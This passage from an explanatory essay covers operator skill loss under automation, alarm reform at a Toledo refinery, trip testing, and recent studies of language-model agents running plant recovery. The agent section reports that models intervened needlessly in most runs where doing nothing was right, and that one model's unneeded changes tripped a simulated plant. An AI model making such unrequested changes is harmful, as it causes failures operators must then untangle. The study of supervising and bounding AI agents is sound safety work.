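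A plant can also vary the degree of automation over time, which researchers call adaptive allocation. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried it with the simulated engine gauges, fuel tanks and aircraft from the earlier complacency experiments. Midway through the second of three sessions, some participants had to look after the gauges by hand for ten minutes. When the automation came back on, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants whose automation had stayed on throughout. Giving the gauges back only to participants who had been monitoring poorly worked about as well. These results come from a flight simulation, and the researchers did not test whether participants also took over better.

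To maintain manual skills, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that seemed laughable, giving them simulator practice. The Idaho figures can be used to estimate how much longer the process would be out of range with regular manual control. In the minute before a customer's change, when little was happening, the process was out of range for 5.9 seconds under manual control and 0.2 under full automation. An hour of manual control in every eight-hour shift would raise the average from 0.2 to about 0.9 seconds a minute, while an hour a week would raise it only to 0.23.

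If crews ran the plant by hand for an hour a week, each crew would practise only every fifth week, because a plant that runs all week needs about five crews. They would also practise when the plant was calm and they were ready, so they would maintain their feel for the valves more than their ability to diagnose a fault. A plant that is hard to control by hand may not tolerate even an hour of manual control. A simulator is safer for such plants, but the training has to resemble the real job closely enough to be useful.

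### Fewer alarms and working trips

After the deaths at Toledo, CSB asked the refinery to stop judging its alarms by a single monthly average, and to reduce the length and peak rate of alarm floods in upsets like the one in 2022. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* recorded what the refinery did about its alarms.

The Ohio Refining Company, which now runs the refinery, rewrote its alarm policy to include the British guidance on upsets. It measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly. It also logs every time a control console gets more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes, and engineers review each entry for ways to prevent a repeat. The company carried out an alarm rationalisation on the crude unit, a process in which staff decide which alarms operators need. The CSB closed its recommendation as satisfied in December 2024, six months after making it.

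The CSB wrote that the rationalisation had "significantly improved" the alarms on the crude unit but published no figures. The size of the improvement matters because the operators in 2022 got an average of 52 alarms every ten minutes. Staff would have to eliminate four out of five to get down to ten, and 96 per cent at the peak of 281 alarms.

A clean-up may reduce the everyday alarm count but do little for a severe upset. Many alarms on a quiet day come from a few badly set instruments, which are easy to fix, while most alarms in a severe upset come from equipment that really is outside its limits. The list of floods is the more promising part of Toledo's reform because it directs engineers to the hours with the most alarms. The refinery could test the new settings by running the recorded measurements from the accident on 20 September 2022 through them and counting the alarms.

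Reducing the number of alarms is also only a means to better decisions. The best evidence that fewer alarms improve decisions is still the Turin experiment, in which novices reacted faster when the system ranked their alarms. To measure how much a plant gains from an alarm clean-up, researchers would need to run a similar trial with experienced operators before and after it.

Automatic trips don't depend on anyone's attention, but a trip that nobody tests can stay broken for years without anyone noticing. Suppose a tank's high-level switch breaks without any sign once in 50 years on average. If technicians test it every year and repair any fault, it will be broken for an average of half a year after each failure, or 1 per cent of the time.

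| Testing | Chance that the switch is broken when the tank needs it | Time between overflows if the tank needs it once a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 1% | 100 years |
| Every five years | 5% | 20 years |
| Never, after 20 years in service | 33% | 3 years |

Testing can also do harm. At Buncefield, staff left the switch disabled after a test because they didn't know what its padlock was for. Suppose one test in 100 ends this way and nobody notices until the next test. With annual tests, the switch is now out of action 2 per cent of the time. Monthly tests would reduce this only to about 1.1 per cent, because they catch broken switches sooner but give staff twelve times as many chances to leave one disabled. After each test, someone has to confirm that the switch is back in service, a small job that any operator can do.

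### Handing the recovery to AI agents

All these remedies still need a person to deal with some failures. Since 2025, researchers have also tested whether software agents based on large language models could take over the operator's part in recovery. In one example, *OperAItor*, agents prevented many of the stops in a simulated plant.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) generated 180 random, abstract maps of a plant's possible states, each with four to 25 states. They asked language models to find a permitted route from a faulty state back to normal running. A separate program checked each route and sent back any errors. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five corrections. In a second test, agents held the temperature of a small laboratory heater about as well as an ordinary controller. If the agents kept failing, the design passed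 control to a cautious fallback program or a human operator.

In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) moved on to two simulated process units. One was a four-tank mixing unit, and its faults were a blockage, a leak, a weak pump, a failed pump and a faulty sensor. The other was a cooled reactor, and its faults were fouling, a weak pump and a cooling valve stuck almost shut. The agents proposed which pumps and valves to use, or new targets for the control loops. Other software simulated each proposal and checked it against the interlocks and operating limits before it was applied to the plant.

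| Model | Mixing unit, recoveries from faults | Reactor, recoveries from faults | Reactor with cooling valve stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50 of 50 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41 of 50 | 23 of 30 | 4 of 10 |

The paper's totals for the mixing unit are higher, 60 of 60 and 51 of 60, apparently because they include ten runs without a fault. The recoveries took roughly half a minute to a minute, which is fast enough for a tank but too slow for a failure that develops within seconds. On the mixing unit, GPT-4o-mini never left out a needed pump or valve. Its mistakes were switching on equipment that should have stayed off, or choosing a bypass when the normal route still worked.

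Both models were small and old by 2026, so stronger ones would probably do better. A more serious limit is that the monitoring software identified each fault for the agents, whereas the operators in the Berlin experiment spent most of their effort doing this themselves. Vyas and colleagues also acknowledge that the simulation can only check responses to faults that engineers have modelled in advance.

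Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, had agents do the diagnosis too, and supervise the whole Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant in which a loop hides a rise in cooling-water temperature. The ordinary control loops kept running underneath. The model could change their targets, switch on additional loops that engineers had prepared, start a prepared procedure, shut the plant down or do nothing, but it could not move a valve directly. Software checked each proposal against fixed limits and, in most cases, also simulated the next six hours with and without the change.

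Alhazmi compared three language models, one of them at two settings, with conventional control in thirteen scenarios, each run three times for 48 simulated hours. In five scenarios, the basic loops could cope and the right response was to do nothing. In another five, the plant would trip on high pressure unless somebody acted. In the last three, the plant had to switch to a different grade of product, which the basic loops could not manage properly.

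| Supervision | Runs ending in a trip | Needless interventions when the right response was to do nothing | Average output (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 15 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 754 |
| All the prepared loops switched on | 0 of 39 | 0 of 15 | 1,123 |
| Nine fixed rules for responding to alarms | 0 of 39 | 4 of 15 | 961 |
| Language models | 3 of 156 | 40 of 60 | 987 to 1,058 |

The models prevented a pressure trip in 59 of the 60 runs that would otherwise have ended in one. Conventional automation prevented it in all 60 and produced more, because engineers had tuned its control loops for this plant in advance. The models' clearest advantage was in diagnosis, where their final answer was right in 60 per cent of runs, against 8 per cent for the fixed rules.

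The other two trips, both involving the model GLM-5.2, happened in runs where the basic loops alone would have kept the plant going. In one, the feed composition was varying. The model diagnosed several faults at once and made five changes in under six hours. These set off a slow swing in the levels of the connected vessels, and one vessel drained until the plant tripped, nearly seven hours after the last change. The safety check had passed each change because it assessed them one at a time and covered only the next six hours.

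GLM-5.2 therefore prevented all 15 pressure trips but caused two trips in 24 runs that would have been safe, or one in twelve. If harmless disturbances outnumber dangerous ones by more than twelve to one, as they probably do in most plants, a supervisor like this would cause more trips than it prevents. The other configurations caused no trips in 72 such runs, but that is too few runs to rule out a rate of one in 25.

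The results may also overstate how well the agents would perform in a real plant, because the agents and the safety check used a simulation that was given the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it. A real plant would have to estimate both from its sensors, which can be faulty, for example stuck at a reading of 60 per cent.

### Whether agents remove the takeover

Each of these designs needs a fallback for when the agents fail. Vyas and colleagues hand control to the plant's safety system. Alhazmi proposes that if the plant stops responding as the model predicted, control should pass to a human operator or to conventional logic that moves the plant to a safe operating point. Agents therefore make takeovers rarer, but those that remain involve faults that neither the control loops nor the agents could handle.

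The operator may also take over a plant in a more confusing state. Before its needless changes caused a trip, GLM-5.2 had altered several targets and switched on loops that had been off. An operator taking over then would have to work out what the agent had done as well as what was wrong. The agent's own diagnosis would be unreliable, since the models misdiagnosed the fault in four runs out of ten. The Berlin students show how readily people accept a plausible diagnosis.

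Even so, making takeovers rarer could reduce the expected loss. In the earlier worked example, the automated plant's operators took over once in ten years, and the expected loss was $15,000 a year. If agents handled nine out of ten takeovers, the expected loss would be only $5,000 a year, even if the operators failed at every remaining one at a cost of $500,000 each time. The agents would cancel this saving if they caused one additional $500,000 failure every 50 years. No one can yet rule this out, because Alhazmi's 156 runs together cover less than a year of operation.

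Under those assumptions, an operator would face a real takeover about once in a century of running the plant, so it would make little sense to rely on experience to prepare them. Teaching operators to recognise when the agents can't handle a situation, and to shut the plant down safely, might be more realistic than expecting them to find a fault that everything else has missed. In a plant that can't simply be shut down, they would still need full takeover skills.

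Designers can choose to keep more operator takeovers. Alhazmi suggests blocking the model from intervening when a forecast shows that the plant will be fine. In a small pilot with one model and four scenarios, a cautious version of this block cut the share of time the model ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100 to 41 per cent. This would give operators plenty of practice but lose most of the labour savings expected from the agents.

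### Official guidance and experience on the factory floor

On 3 December 2025, nine cybersecurity and intelligence agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The voluntary guidance covers the use of machine learning in general, as well as language models and agents, in equipment that monitors and controls physical processes.

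The agencies repeat Bainbridge's concern about skills almost exactly, warning that heavy reliance on AI "may cause OT personnel to lose manual skills" that they would need when the AI fails. They recommend training people to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, voltage readings or their own senses, and to know what to do when it is wrong. They leave each plant to work out how much manual practice this takes.

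They also want plants to have "failsafe mechanisms that revert to traditional automation or manual" operation. The operator has fewer jobs to take on at once if the plant reverts to traditional automation. In Alhazmi's simulation, for example, the basic loops would still hold the plant's flows and levels if the language model stopped. If an AI system has replaced a plant's basic loops, the operator has to work the valves by hand when it is turned off. A plant can therefore make a takeover easier by adding AI above its existing controls and keeping those controls in working order.

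CISA and its partners say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants. The agencies accept that people may have trouble stopping an active AI system in time, since problems can grow before operators notice them, but they still advise against letting AI control equipment without a person in the loop. They expect this involvement to keep operators trained for emergencies. Laboratory evidence gives that expectation limited support, because people who only approve a machine's actions get little practice at choosing or carrying them out. In the Berlin experiment, the students whose aid acted with their consent were the ones who had trouble when they worked without the aid.

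The automation company Rockwell already uses agentic AI systems at its plant in Singapore, according to IndustryWeek's *Rockwell's Singapore Lighthouse Plant Heavily Leverages AI* (2026). Public accounts of failures are scarce. The closest case seems to be a minor one at Nissan's car plant in Smyrna, Tennessee, where mobile robots haul parts and find their own way around obstructions. The News International's *Nissan's factory robots got stuck in their own traffic jam* (2026) reports that the software briefly sent two robots to the same spot at the same time. Nothing in that account links the jam to a language model, and ordinary scheduling software can make the same mistake.

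The lack of documented accidents is weak evidence that agents are safe, because so few plants use them and companies have no general duty to publish accidents that end harmlessly. Even if 100 plants had each used agents for a year without an accident, the true rate could still be as high as three accidents a year across those plants.
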